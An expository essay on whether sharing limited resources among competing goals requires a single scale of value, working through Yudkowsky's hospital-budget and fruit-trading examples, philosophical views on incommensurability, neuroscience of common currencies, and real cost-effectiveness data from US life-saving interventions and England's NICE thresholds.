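# Does sharing resources among subgoals require a single scale of value?

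## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The common-currency argument concerns any agent, whether a person, institution, animal or machine, that pursues several things at once and has too little time, money or attention for all of them. According to the argument, the agent can divide what it has without waste only if it trades its pursuits against one another at consistent rates, and an agent with consistent rates values everything it pursues on a single scale. Versions of this argument appear in economics, moral philosophy, animal behaviour and neuroscience, but they differ on what the scale measures. Economists speak of utility, behavioural ecologists of fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants), and some physiologists of pleasure. Other writers deny that there is any such scale.

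### A week with two subgoals

Suppose a doctoral student, Ingrid, has twenty free hours this week, ten in the mornings and ten in the evenings. She wants to write her thesis and learn Portuguese. A *subgoal* is something an agent pursues that competes with its other pursuits for the same resources, so these are two of her subgoals. A *resource* is something limited that helps with many subgoals, in her case hours. In a morning hour she can write three pages or learn thirty Portuguese words, and in an evening hour she can write one page or learn twenty words.

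| Mornings | Evenings | Pages | Words | Words plus 15 × pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Thesis | 10 | 300 | 450 |
| Half and half | Portuguese | 15 | 350 | 575 |
| Thesis | Portuguese | 30 | 200 | 650 |
| Thesis | Thesis | 40 | 0 | 600 |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Out of habit, Ingrid studies in the mornings and writes in the evenings, which is the plan in the top row of the table. The plan below it would have given her more pages and more words for the same hours. Her plan is therefore *dominated*, meaning that another available plan is better for at least one subgoal and worse for none. Every other plan in the table is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no available plan dominates it.

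Her mistake shows up in her *exchange rates*. An exchange rate is how much of one thing an agent will give up for one more unit of another. In the mornings she chose thirty words over three pages, so a page was worth at most ten words to her. In the evenings she chose one page over twenty words, so a page was worth at least twenty. No single rate fits both choices. If she had written in the mornings and studied in the evenings, any rate between ten and twenty words a page would have fit both.

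Suppose the rate is fifteen. The last column of the table then scores each week by adding the words to fifteen times the pages, and the plan with thesis mornings and Portuguese evenings scores highest. The fixed multipliers, one for a word and fifteen for a page, are *weights*. The score is a *common currency*, a single quantity on which all of an agent's options can be compared. One more morning hour would add up to 45 points to the score, and one more evening hour up to 20. These figures are the *shadow prices* of her hours. A resource's shadow price is what one more unit of it would add to the objective at its best use.

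Ingrid's rate need not stay at fifteen words a page. In the week before a Portuguese exam, she might give up a page for five words. A *local rate* holds only at one moment, in one context or at one level of holdings. Much of the dispute is about the extent to which an agent can share resources among its subgoals using only local rates.

### The argument in steps

1. An agent's subgoals compete for the same limited resources.
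2. Every way of dividing the resources implies exchange rates between the subgoals, whether or not the agent has ever thought of any.
3. Where the implied rates conflict, the agent wastes resources, because it could shift them so as to do better on one subgoal and no worse on the others.
4. Rates that do not conflict fit together on one scale, on which each subgoal has its price.
5. So an agent that wastes nothing has one scale of value.

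Step 2 establishes less than it seems to. Ingrid's best plan shows only that her rate is somewhere between ten and twenty words a page. If she instead put her thesis absolutely first, so that no number of words could make up for a lost page (philosophers call such a ranking lexical), she would write for all twenty hours and waste nothing. An observer would infer a rate of more than twenty words a page, although she would not trade at any rate.

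Step 3 holds only if the agent wants more of each thing and can move the resource. If the only library with her sources opened at six in the evening, writing in the evenings would not be a waste.

Step 4 is mostly arithmetic. If a page trades for fifteen words and a kilometre of running for five, then a page has to trade for three kilometres. Once all such rates agree, one can express every value in the same unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, argues for steps 2 to 4 in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using a hospital budget and fruit as examples. He wrote the essay partly to explain why one might expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they had utilities. He notes that doubling all the numbers would not change the agent's behaviour, and that apples could serve as the unit. The argument does not imply that the agent ought to want utility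 in addition to the fruit.

### Four things that "one scale" can mean

Step 5 is ambiguous, and people who accept the argument under one reading often go on to use it under another.

The most modest reading is that the agent has *one set of prices at one moment*. All the decisions Ingrid makes this week fit the same rate, or the same narrow range of rates, but next week's decisions need not. This reading follows directly from steps 1 to 4, provided that she can move her hours around within the week and that some reallocation is possible wherever her rates conflict.

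A much stronger reading is that she has *the same prices at all times*, valuing a page at fifteen words every week. The five steps do not establish this, and a perfectly consistent agent's prices will usually change. Let *p* be the pages she has written and *w* the words she has learned, and suppose her objective is 2 ln *p* + ln *w*, so that each further page or word adds a little less than the one before. One more page adds about 2/*p* to the objective and one more word about 1/*w*, so a page is worth about 2*w*/*p* words. At 30 pages and 200 words, that is about thirteen. If she wrote another 30 pages and learned no new words, it would fall to under seven, though her objective had not changed. Constant prices require the extra assumption, built into fixed weights, that the value of a page in words never depends on how many pages or words she already has.

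The reading between these two is *one unchanging objective behind changing prices*. The formula with the logarithms is an example, because the rates change but a single function accounts for all of them. Reaching this reading requires applying step 3 to a whole sequence of choices over time. In Yudkowsky's example of what can go wrong in a sequence, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of something and no more of anything else.

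Alice may not have wasted anything. If she simply came to like apples more as the afternoon went on, every trade served the tastes she had when she made it. The loss appears only when we add up the whole afternoon's trades, and someone who thinks that an agent may revise its objectives will ask why the earlier Alice's trades should be counted together with the later Alice's. An agent whose objective changes also loses in this way only if it is actually offered the trades that would bring it back to where it started.

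On the last reading, the scale is *a quantity represented in the agent*, something in the brain or the program that the agent consults when it chooses. The argument's steps don't describe how an agent arrives at its allocation, so this reading needs a separate premise about mechanism. Ingrid, for example, could have reached the efficient plan by copying a friend's timetable. Yudkowsky grants the point for his hospital administrator, whose spending may fit a figure for the value of a life even though he may never let himself think of one.

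### Where the rate comes from

The steps require Ingrid to have some rate, but they don't specify what determines it. That depends largely on why she wants the two things.

Perhaps she wants both because she hopes for a lectureship in Lisbon. Her chance of getting the job is then the common measure. If another page raises that chance by 0.3 percentage points and another word raises it by 0.02, a page is worth fifteen words. She can be right or wrong about this, because when subgoals serve one further goal, their exchange rate is a fact about how much each helps to bring that goal about.

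Now suppose she wants both the thesis and the language for their own sakes. Facts about causes no longer fix the rate. The plan in the top row of the table is still wasteful, since it leaves her with less of both. The other four plans are all Pareto-efficient, so wanting to avoid waste doesn't help her choose among them. The rate has to come from her preferences, which may not be definite enough to supply one. She may have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. For example, she might be unable to decide between a week of only writing and a week of only Portuguese, and still be unable to decide when somebody offers to add a page to the first. If she decides by tossing a coin, her week will be efficient and an observer will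 be able to assign her a rate, but that rate will reflect the coin toss as much as her preferences.

The classic argument for a single standard comes from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic*. Mill observes that people who practise an art take its end for granted. Builders assume that buildings are desirable, and doctors assume that curing disease is. People rarely ask for a justification until one end competes with another for precedence. Mill thinks there must then be a single standard for comparing ends. If there were several ultimate principles, the same conduct could be right under one and wrong under another, and we would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". Mill proposes the happiness of all sentient beings as the standard.

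Mill argues from conflict between ends rather than from waste, and conflict supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Even if every dispute between two ends needs an umpire, it does not follow that one umpire must settle them all. An umpire could also decide without measuring, by following an order of precedence or having the ends take turns. Mill later draws a distinction that does carry over to the modern debate. He has a single standard for judging conduct but does not expect people to consult it each time they act. He says that happiness should justify and control all ends without being the end of every action, and that people may do best by cultivating a nobility of character that sometimes disregards it.

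Many philosophers reject the single standard, and Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, distinguishes two things they might mean. Items are incommensurable if no common unit measures them precisely, and incomparable if no positive relation of value, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Incommensurable items can still be comparable, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. So Ingrid might rank whole weeks from best to worst with no unit of value in mind. If her ranking is fine enough, it will still yield exchange rates, such as the number of words that would just make up for a lost page.

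Chang also holds that every comparison is a comparison in some respect, which she calls its covering value. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present. For the student bound for Lisbon, the covering value is her chances of getting the job. For the student who wants both things for their own sake, it would have to be something like a good week or a good life, and such phrases may be too vague to set a price. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) go further and propose that people compare options only by covering values that are not universal and that may reflect their goals, motivations or states at the time. If they are right, there can be prices at each moment without an unchanging objective that determines them.

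### Currencies in behaviour and currencies in the head

Scientists who study behaviour also make versions of this argument. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to find a common currency for the costs and benefits of different actions. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, drew on experiments with rats and wrote that, if choice is to be orderly, "the utility of all competing resources must be represented on a single, common dimension". They give the example of a shopper who finds the same potatoes at two dollars a kilogram from one grocer and ten French francs from another, and has to convert one price into the other to tell which is the better deal. The shopper then faces a harder choice, between cheese and ham at equal prices, for which there is no published exchange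 rate. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, reasons that an organism has to rank its needs when they conflict, and proposes that it uses pleasure as the currency for ranking them.

These statements sound alike, but the philosopher David Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, warns against treating them as the same. He uses *ultimate currency* for a scale that describes the pattern of an agent's choices. Any single ranking that at least approximately fits the behaviour counts. The scale may be evolutionary, if its values stand for contributions to fitness, or subjective, if they only summarise what the individual prefers. The two can differ, since laboratory animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. A *proximal currency* is a scale that the agent represents and uses in choosing. Spurrett's example is the ordinary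 chess program, which scores each position it examines and uses the scores to pick its move. McNamara and Houston were writing about an ultimate currency, and Shizgal and Conover were writing about a proximal one.

Researchers disagree about how much consistency an ultimate currency requires. Spurrett points out that behavioural psychologists accept an agent that values rewards in inverse proportion to their delay, although such an agent can switch its preference between an early small reward and a later large one merely because time has passed. They accept it because they want to predict behaviour, and the pattern is regular enough for that. Most economists object that predictable reversals expose the agent to a money pump. So a scale can describe behaviour well without being the scale in step 4.

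Spurrett uses the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* to show that orderly behaviour need not involve a proximal currency. The slug eats almost any flesh it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while it is laying them. During egg-laying it releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth. The hormone overrides feeding without any comparison of values, although a biologist can describe the restraint in terms of fitness, as if the slug had weighed the value of a meal against the value of its young.

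The slug does make some comparisons. The review *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes how early researchers thought its behaviour followed a fixed hierarchy, in which escape suppresses feeding and feeding suppresses withdrawal from touch, but later work found something closer to a weighing of costs and benefits. Very hungry slugs will attack mildly noxious stimuli such as acidic seawater, while well-fed ones turn away from food. Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues (2012), in *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*, trace this to the level of excitation in the network of neurons that drives feeding, where hunger, the qualities of the stimulus and the memory of past odours add up. In isolated nervous systems, raising that excitation switched the motor signal from a turn away from the stimulus to a turn towards it. Because the level of excitation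 sums several considerations and then steers the choice, it looks a good deal like a proximal currency, at least for foraging, although the slug seems to settle another trade-off with a hormone.

Inferring an internal scale of value from orderly behaviour requires evidence about the particular choice. Spurrett lists three arguments for such a scale, or "proximal currency". Some authors argue that it best explains the order they observe. Others argue that when a body can do only one thing at a time, a unified measure of value would be useful for deciding which action to take. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains register value, claim to have more or less observed the currency in use. All three arguments have critics, including Spurrett. His earlier paper, *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (2009), reconstructs the argument that competing options must have values on a common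 scale and concludes that its strong form fails.

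## A hospital budget: how one price arises when nothing is wasted

The common-currency argument is at its strongest when an agent has only one thing to maximise and can spend its money anywhere. Robert, the hospital administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is in that position. Yudkowsky took him from a psychology experiment published in 2000. In the experiment, Robert could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs, and most subjects got angry at him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky replies that the other needs include saving other people's lives. He gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options like these:

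| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A new dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

This Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and does not care about money. Suppose he pays for the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. He could cancel the transplant, buy the machine, save three people instead of one and still have $900,000 left. If no swaps like this remain, he must be accepting everything that costs less per life than some cut-off and rejecting everything that costs more. If the most expensive life he pays for costs $500,000 and the cheapest he turns down costs $600,000, any cut-off between the two fits his choices equally well.

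The price comes from the limited budget, since Robert places no value on money. A dollar spent on one ward can't be used to save anyone on another, and because dollars are interchangeable, the loss is the same for every dollar.

Large options complicate this. Yudkowsky mentions one that would save a hundred thousand lives for $200 million. That is only $2,000 a life, but Robert doesn't have $200 million. Or he might have $4 million left after buying all the better options, which isn't enough to save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. Yudkowsky says that even then Robert acts like someone with a consistent price who buys the best options he can afford.

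Sometimes, though, it is a mistake to start with the options that cost least per life saved. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and three options. One costs $6 million and saves 13 lives, and the other two cost $5 million each and save 10 lives each. The $6 million option costs least per life, at about $460,000, but if he buys it he can't afford either of the others. He saves more people, 20 in total, by buying the other two at $500,000 per life. No single price per life is consistent with paying $500,000 and refusing to pay $460,000, even though he has wasted nothing.

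This matters less when each option costs little compared with the budget. If Robert works down his list from the lowest cost per life and stops at the first option he can't afford, he falls short of the best possible plan by fewer lives than that option would have saved. With a budget of $100 million and options that mostly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a single price gets him very close to the best plan.

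### Deriving the price

The price is exact when Robert can divide his money as finely as he likes. Suppose he has two wards and 100 million dollars. Spending *x* million on the first ward saves 6√*x* lives, and spending *y* million on the second saves 8√*y*. The square roots mean that each further million saves fewer people than the one before. He wants to maximise

6√*x* + 8√*y*, subject to *x* + *y* = 100.

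The standard method is to attach a charge, λ, to each million he spends, and to maximise

6√*x* + 8√*y* − λ(*x* + *y* − 100).

The charge is called a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, a little more spending on either ward must add exactly as much as it costs. One more million saves about 3/√*x* lives on the first ward and 4/√*y* on the second, so

3/√*x* = λ and 4/√*y* = λ.

This gives *x* = 9/λ² and *y* = 16/λ². The two must add up to 100, so 25/λ² = 100 and λ = 0.5. Robert should spend 36 million on the first ward, which saves 36 people, and 64 million on the second, which saves 64.

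The multiplier is the shadow price of his money. An extra million would save half a life on either ward, so at the margin a life costs $2 million. If an extra million saved more lives on one ward than on the other, he could save more people by moving money there. With more than two wards, every ward that receives money must have the same marginal return, and the first dollar spent on any other ward must have a return no higher than that.

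Equal marginal returns identify the best plan only because the returns diminish. If the wards saved *x*² and *y*² lives, an even split would equalise the marginal returns but save the fewest lives, and Robert should instead give everything to one ward.

Suppose his budget rises to $400 million. The same equations give λ = 0.25, with $144 million for the first ward and $256 million for the second. An extra $1 million now saves a quarter of a life, so a life costs $4 million at the margin. The price has doubled although Robert's objective hasn't changed. If he had insisted on the old price of $2 million a life, he would have stopped after spending $100 million and left $300 million unspent. To spend efficiently, he has to keep the same objective and let the price change with the budget.

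The same example gives an idea of how much harm inconsistency does. If Robert splits his 100 million evenly, the marginal return on the second ward is a third higher than on the first, but he still saves 99 people, one fewer than under the best plan. The loss is small because, near the best plan, the extra lives he saves in one ward almost make up for those he loses in the other. Larger errors do much more harm. If he gave 90 million to the first ward and 10 million to the second, he would save only 82 people.

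### Two kinds of lives

So far Robert has counted all lives equally. Yudkowsky also considers a Robert who thinks one ten-year-old is worth five seventy-year-olds, and who would move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. This changes little, because Robert still maximises one total. The case is harder if Robert wants to save both children and old people but has no ratio for weighing one against the other.

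Suppose the first ward treats children, the second treats old people, and Robert splits his 100 million evenly, which saves about 42 children and 57 old people. The even split was slightly wasteful when he counted all lives equally, but it is Pareto-efficient if he has no ratio between the groups. An observer could still work out a ratio from the split. Moving a million from the children's ward to the other would, on average, lose 0.42 of a child's life and save 0.57 of an old person's. Robert doesn't move money in either direction, so he acts as if a child were worth about one and a third old people.

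There is a ratio like this for every efficient plan, as long as the set of possible results is *convex*, meaning that Robert can always achieve the average of any two possible results, or better. Diminishing returns ensure this, because if he averages two spending plans, he saves at least the average number of people in each group. On a graph with children along one axis and old people along the other, the possible results form a region whose outer edge bulges outwards. At any point on the edge, a ruler can touch the region with the whole region on one side of it. The slope of the ruler gives a weight for each group, and with those weights the plan at that point has the highest weighted total of all the possible plans. This is the supporting hyperplane theorem, and the weights are called *supporting weights*.

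The theorem shows that the weights exist, but Robert may never have used them. Suppose he splits the money evenly to avoid a row between the two wards. If a new treatment doubled the number of children saved at every level of spending and he kept splitting evenly, the implied worth of a child would drop from one and a third old people to two thirds of an old person. Both allocations would be efficient, but the implied worth would have halved without a matching change in his opinion of children.

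The ratio starts to constrain Robert when he has to be consistent across a larger budget. Suppose he runs two hospitals with 100 million each, one with the old treatment for children and one with the new, and splits the money evenly in both. Each hospital is efficient by itself, but the two together are not. He could move a million from children to old people at the hospital with the old treatment, and a million from old people to children at the hospital with the new one. At the margin, he would save about 0.4 more children's lives per million moved and as many old people as before. To remove the waste, he has to use the same ratio in both hospitals, but he can choose any ratio.

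### When no weights fit

Yudkowsky claims that either we can view Robert as giving the two age groups consistent relative values, or Robert could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. This is true when the set of options is convex, but it can fail when options are indivisible.

Suppose Robert can afford only one of three programmes. The first saves 40 children, the second saves 40 old people, and the third saves 15 of each. Neither of the first two dominates the third, since each saves nobody in one of the groups. But no weights make the third the best choice. If a child counts for *a* and an old person for *b*, the programmes score 40*a*, 40*b* and 15*a* + 15*b*. The larger of the first two scores is at least their average, 20*a* + 20*b*, which is more than the third programme's score.

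If Robert chooses the even programme anyway, his rates conflict. He gives up 25 children for 15 old people when he refuses (4, 0), so a child is worth at most 0.6 of an old person to him. He also gives up 25 old people for 15 children when he refuses (0, 4), so a child is worth at least 1.67 old people to him. Ingrid's rates conflicted in the same way, but she could have rearranged her week and had more of both things. Robert can't get more of both, so he wastes nothing even though his rates conflict.

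The example rules out fixed weights, but he may still be following a single, unchanging objective. Suppose he scores each programme by adding the square root of the number of children saved to the square root of the number of old people saved (still in tens). The even programme then gets 2.45 and the others get 2 each, because the first people saved in either group count for more than later ones.

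A defender of weights can reply that Robert could instead toss a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4), which yields (2, 2) on average and beats the even programme for both groups. If he may also use biased coins, he can reach every average between two programmes. The set of average results is then convex, so every efficient point on it again has supporting weights.

This reply assumes that Robert should judge a plan by its average result. Once the coin has landed, he will have saved forty people from one group and nobody from the other, and neither outcome dominates saving fifteen of each. If he applies the square-root objective to what actually happens, the toss is worth 2 whichever way it lands, so he should refuse it. The reply also assumes that he will stick to the result after seeing which group has lost.

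The reply is much stronger if Robert faces the same choice many times and cares about the totals. Over ten years he could fund the children's programme five times and the old people's five times. That would save 200 people in each group, compared with 150 if he chose the even programme every year, and he wouldn't need to toss a coin. But he would have to be content with years in which he saved no children.

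### What Americans paid for a year of life

Real budgets contain many options, so indivisibility should matter less. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) gathered published economic analyses of ways to prevent premature death in the United States. The 587 interventions ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per life-year was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for injury reduction, and $2.8 million for toxin control.

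A country can face a wide spread of costs without waste if it leaves the expensive items unfunded. In a 1996 study, Tengs and John Graham examined which items the country pays for, using the 185 interventions for which they had national data. Heinzerling (2002) quotes their main results in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. By moving the same money to where it would save the most lives, the country could save an additional 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, it could save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less.

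Tengs gave more detail in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The 185 interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, but the same money could have saved 1.23 million. The possible saving of $31.1 billion is larger than the $21.4 billion spent, presumably because some of the neglected interventions save more money than they cost. Tengs and her colleagues found no relationship between how cost-effective an intervention was and how widely it was used.

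One of her examples is a real version of Robert's liver and dialysis machine. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of those newborns went unscreened. Moving $45,000 a year from the controls to the screening would have added 192 years of life. By my arithmetic, the phosphorus workers would have lost about three days of life in total.

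Tengs also plots the most life-years that could be saved at each level of spending. The slope of this curve gives the price, as in the example with the two wards. If the country spent the $21.4 billion efficiently, the last intervention it paid for would cost about $600,000 per life-year. With a smaller efficient budget, the figure might be $100,000 or $10,000. The country actually paid about $37,000 per life-year on average. This is far below $600,000, but money would still have done more good elsewhere, which one can't tell from an average.

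She also compares rules for dividing about $210 million among ten of the interventions:

| How to divide the money | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| As at the time of the study | 7,645 |
| Largest total saving of life-years first | 8,357 |
| Lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

Ranking interventions by cost per life-year is the best rule, but funding those that affect the most people comes within four per cent of it without using a price. This second rule could do much worse with a different list of interventions.

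### Could anyone have moved the money?

Heinzerling, a law professor, objects that much of the money Tengs and Graham reallocated was never spent. Of the 90 environmental measures in their 1996 study, the Environmental Protection Agency implemented only eleven. Tengs later said that they had assumed zero implementation for just 20 of the 185 interventions, so they must have treated at least 59 rules that the agency never put into force as if they were at least partly in effect. Tengs replied that, according to experts the team interviewed, some controls might have been in use even without a rule. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt measures this expensive. If she is right, the figure of 60,200 lives is too high, but she could not work out by how much because the published study doesn't list which measures were counted as implemented.

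This doesn't affect the sickle cell example, in which the expensive controls were fully in force. But even there, it is hard to say who could have made the swap. Robert controls his whole budget, whereas the $21.4 billion came from both public agencies and private parties. A phosphorus company that saved money on emission controls would have had no reason to spend it on screening newborns. The figures show that the country as a whole could have done better, but not that any agent in it was trading at inconsistent rates.

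Heinzerling also objects to the study's objective, which counted only life-years and so left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, both among the main things that environmental rules are meant to prevent. And she objects to counting years instead of lives, because it gives less protection to the old. A single price cannot settle this dispute, since a price that is uniform per life-year is uneven per life, and vice versa. At $42,000 per life-year, saving someone with forty years left is worth $1.68 million, and saving someone with ten years left is worth $420,000. Paying the same amount for every life would mean paying four times as much per year for the older person.

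### The price of a year of health in England

England has an official price for gains in health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or an equivalent mixture of longer and better life. For many years NICE considered a medicine good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that this range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 (NICE, 2025), and the new range was in use by April 2026 (NICE, 2026).

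If the NHS wants to produce as much health as it can, the right threshold is the shadow price of its budget, or the cost of producing one more QALY with its existing services. Funding a medicine that costs more than this per QALY takes more health from other patients than it gives to those who receive it.

Claxton, Rice and colleagues estimated that cost in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015). They used spending data from the local bodies that then ran health care in England to estimate how changes in spending affected deaths from particular diseases, and converted these effects into life-years and then QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per additional QALY in 2008, with a probability of 0.89 that the true figure was below £20,000. They also found that changes in spending affected health more where local bodies were under more financial pressure,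 as we would expect from diminishing returns. This suggests that a new medicine that forces cuts does more harm than the central figure implies.

Later estimates are mostly lower. Lomas, Martin and Claxton, in *Estimating the Marginal Productivity of the English National Health Service*, found costs between £5,000 and £15,000 per QALY for 2003 to 2012, rising faster than NHS prices. Martin, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health*, estimated about £7,000 for the NHS as a whole from 2016/17 data. Their estimate for locally commissioned services was about £8,000, and they were less certain about primary care and specialised services. They concluded that extra money would probably do the most good in primary and local care, which would mean that marginal returns are unequal within the NHS too.

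If these figures are right, new medicines are an expensive way to buy health. When a medicine costs £35,000 per QALY, the new upper limit, other patients lose nearly three QALYs for each one gained by the patients who take it on Claxton's figure, and five on the 2023 estimate, ignoring inflation.

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health* that 183 drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the figure that the Department of Health and Social Care uses, the NHS could have produced 5 million QALYs with the same money, so the net loss was about 1.25 million QALYs.

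This result depends heavily on the £15,000. The drugs cost almost exactly £20,000 per QALY on average, so if the NHS's other services produced health at more than £20,000 per QALY, the drugs would produce more health for the money. On Claxton's estimate this is unlikely, but the estimate has critics. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research body that receives funding from the British pharmaceutical industry, makes two objections. The first, in OHE (2015), is that a shortage of data forced Claxton and his colleagues to rely on many strong assumptions. They themselves acknowledged substantial uncertainty. They could observe deaths but not quality of life in each area, so much of the step from mortality to QALYs did rest on assumption.

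The other objection is closer to the common-currency argument. OHE (2013) suggests that local health bodies may have been trying to achieve something broader than QALYs. If so, a programme with a very high cost per QALY may be good value by their own standard. I think this is a fair point about what the data can prove, but it is too easy to make, because almost any pattern of spending looks efficient if we can add whatever benefits are needed to explain it. The objection becomes interesting only when someone names the broader benefit and shows that spending follows it elsewhere too.

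The ABPI, the industry's trade body, disputes the cost figures. Its *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* points out that companies pay back NHS spending on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. Naci and colleagues took their costs from NICE's appraisals, so they seem not to have counted these repayments. Counting them would make the loss smaller.

### Paying different rates on purpose

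NICE openly lets the NHS pay more than the standard rate for some kinds of health. It says the NHS pays about 10 per cent more on average for certain curative treatments, and can also pay more where a disease involves significant health inequalities, as with gene editing for sickle cell disease. For medicines against ultra-rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

Such differences are compatible with a single scale if the NHS values more than QALYs. Someone who thinks a year of health matters more for a patient society has neglected can give it a higher weight, just as Yudkowsky's second Robert gave a higher weight to children. But the weight should then apply to everything the NHS does for that patient. If the NHS pays ten times the usual rate per QALY for the medicine of a patient with an ultra-rare disease, but only the usual rate for her nursing and physiotherapy,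 it could make her healthier by moving money from the medicine to the other care.

NICE gives a different reason for the ultra-rare threshold, which is that the higher price reflects how hard it is to create medicines, and gather evidence about them, for very small groups of patients. On Robert's reasoning, if a life is expensive to save, that is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. NICE's reason makes more sense as a claim that companies will develop such medicines only if they expect a high price. The NHS would then be buying health for future patients as well, and the higher rate would be justified if it led to enough new medicines. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between diseases.

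The government's reasons for raising the standard threshold lie mostly outside the health budget. NICE's announcement says the change is meant to improve conditions for pharmaceutical companies in the United Kingdom. According to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, it was part of a trade deal with the United States, under which British pharmaceutical exports will face no American tariff for at least three years. OHE also argues that thresholds should change as the constraints on a health system change. The two-ward example supports that in principle, since Robert's price doubled when his budget quadrupled. But a higher threshold is right for health only if the cost of producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS has risen to match it, and existing estimates put that cost well below even the old threshold.

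So the case for the rise has to rest on what the country gains besides health. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year, and NHS patients elsewhere will lose some care to pay for them. A government may reasonably accept that loss in return for investment and exports. In *How Effective is Marginal Healthcare Expenditure?*, Martin, Lomas and colleagues say they think NICE's guidance probably does more harm than good to health overall, but they allow that there may be legitimate reasons for accepting the harm. They add that without estimates like theirs, nobody is likely to spell those reasons out.

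## Trades that go in a circle: when exchange rates can be exploited

Robert wasted money by dividing it badly between his wards. An agent can also waste resources by trading with other people at inconsistent rates. Alice, the fruit trader in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, lost three apples this way. She gave eight apples for two oranges and an orange for two apples. For neither trade to be a loss, an orange would have to be worth at least four apples to her but also at most two.

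### Prices or a loss

Yudkowsky extends his claim about Robert's two age groups to any number of fruits, saying that a trader either has consistent relative values or could have ended up with more fruit. He notes that his examples are intuitive arguments that such a theorem should exist, but don't prove one.

There is such a theorem. Take a list of trades that an agent accepts, and suppose it would also accept them in any combination, repeated or scaled up or down as often as anyone likes. Then exactly one of these is true:

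- Every good can have a positive price such that none of the trades is a loss at those prices.
- Some combination of the trades leaves the agent with less of something and no more of anything.

Let the vector *t*ₖ list the changes that trade *k* makes to the agent's holdings. Either there is a price vector *p* with all entries positive such that *p* · *t*ₖ ≥ 0 for every trade, or there are multiples *a*ₖ ≥ 0 such that the sum of the *a*ₖ*t*ₖ has at least one negative entry and no positive ones. Alice's trades, with apples listed before oranges, are (−8, 2), (2, −1) and (3, −1). Making each trade once changes her holdings by (−3, 0), a loss of three apples.

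Both can't be true at once. If no single trade loses value at the prices *p*, no combination does, but giving up apples for nothing loses value at any positive price. We can see why one of them must be true by drawing Alice's trades as arrows from a single point, with the change in apples running across the page and the change in oranges running up it. She can reach a region of the page by stretching the arrows and laying them end to end. The pure losses lie below and to the left of the starting point. If her region contains none of them, a ruler through the starting point will separate her region from the losses, and its steepness gives the price of an apple in oranges. Robert's supporting weights came from a ruler in the same way. Alice's region does contain pure losses, so no ruler can separate them from it.

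The argument depends on the assumption that trades can be repeated and scaled. Suppose Alice makes only the first two trades, once each, and ends up with two apples and two oranges. Her rates conflict just as before, but she has more oranges than the one she started with, and skipping either trade would have left her with less of one fruit. Her result is dominated only if she could have made half of the first trade, giving four apples for one orange, and then stopped with four apples and two oranges. If the other trader sells oranges only in pairs, the conflict does her no harm. Indivisible programmes left the same gap in the argument in Robert's case.

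Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, prove a version of the theorem for bets. The goods are dollars in different circumstances, such as a dollar if it rains, and the prices take the form of probabilities. They trace the result to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who showed in 1937 that a bookmaker can rule out a certain loss only by setting prices that obey the laws of probability. Their proof assumes that an agent willing to accept each of two bets separately will also accept both together. They defend this assumption for small bets, which change the agent's wealth too little to affect its other preferences. Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, derives positive prices for financial assets that anyone can buy or sell at the going rate.

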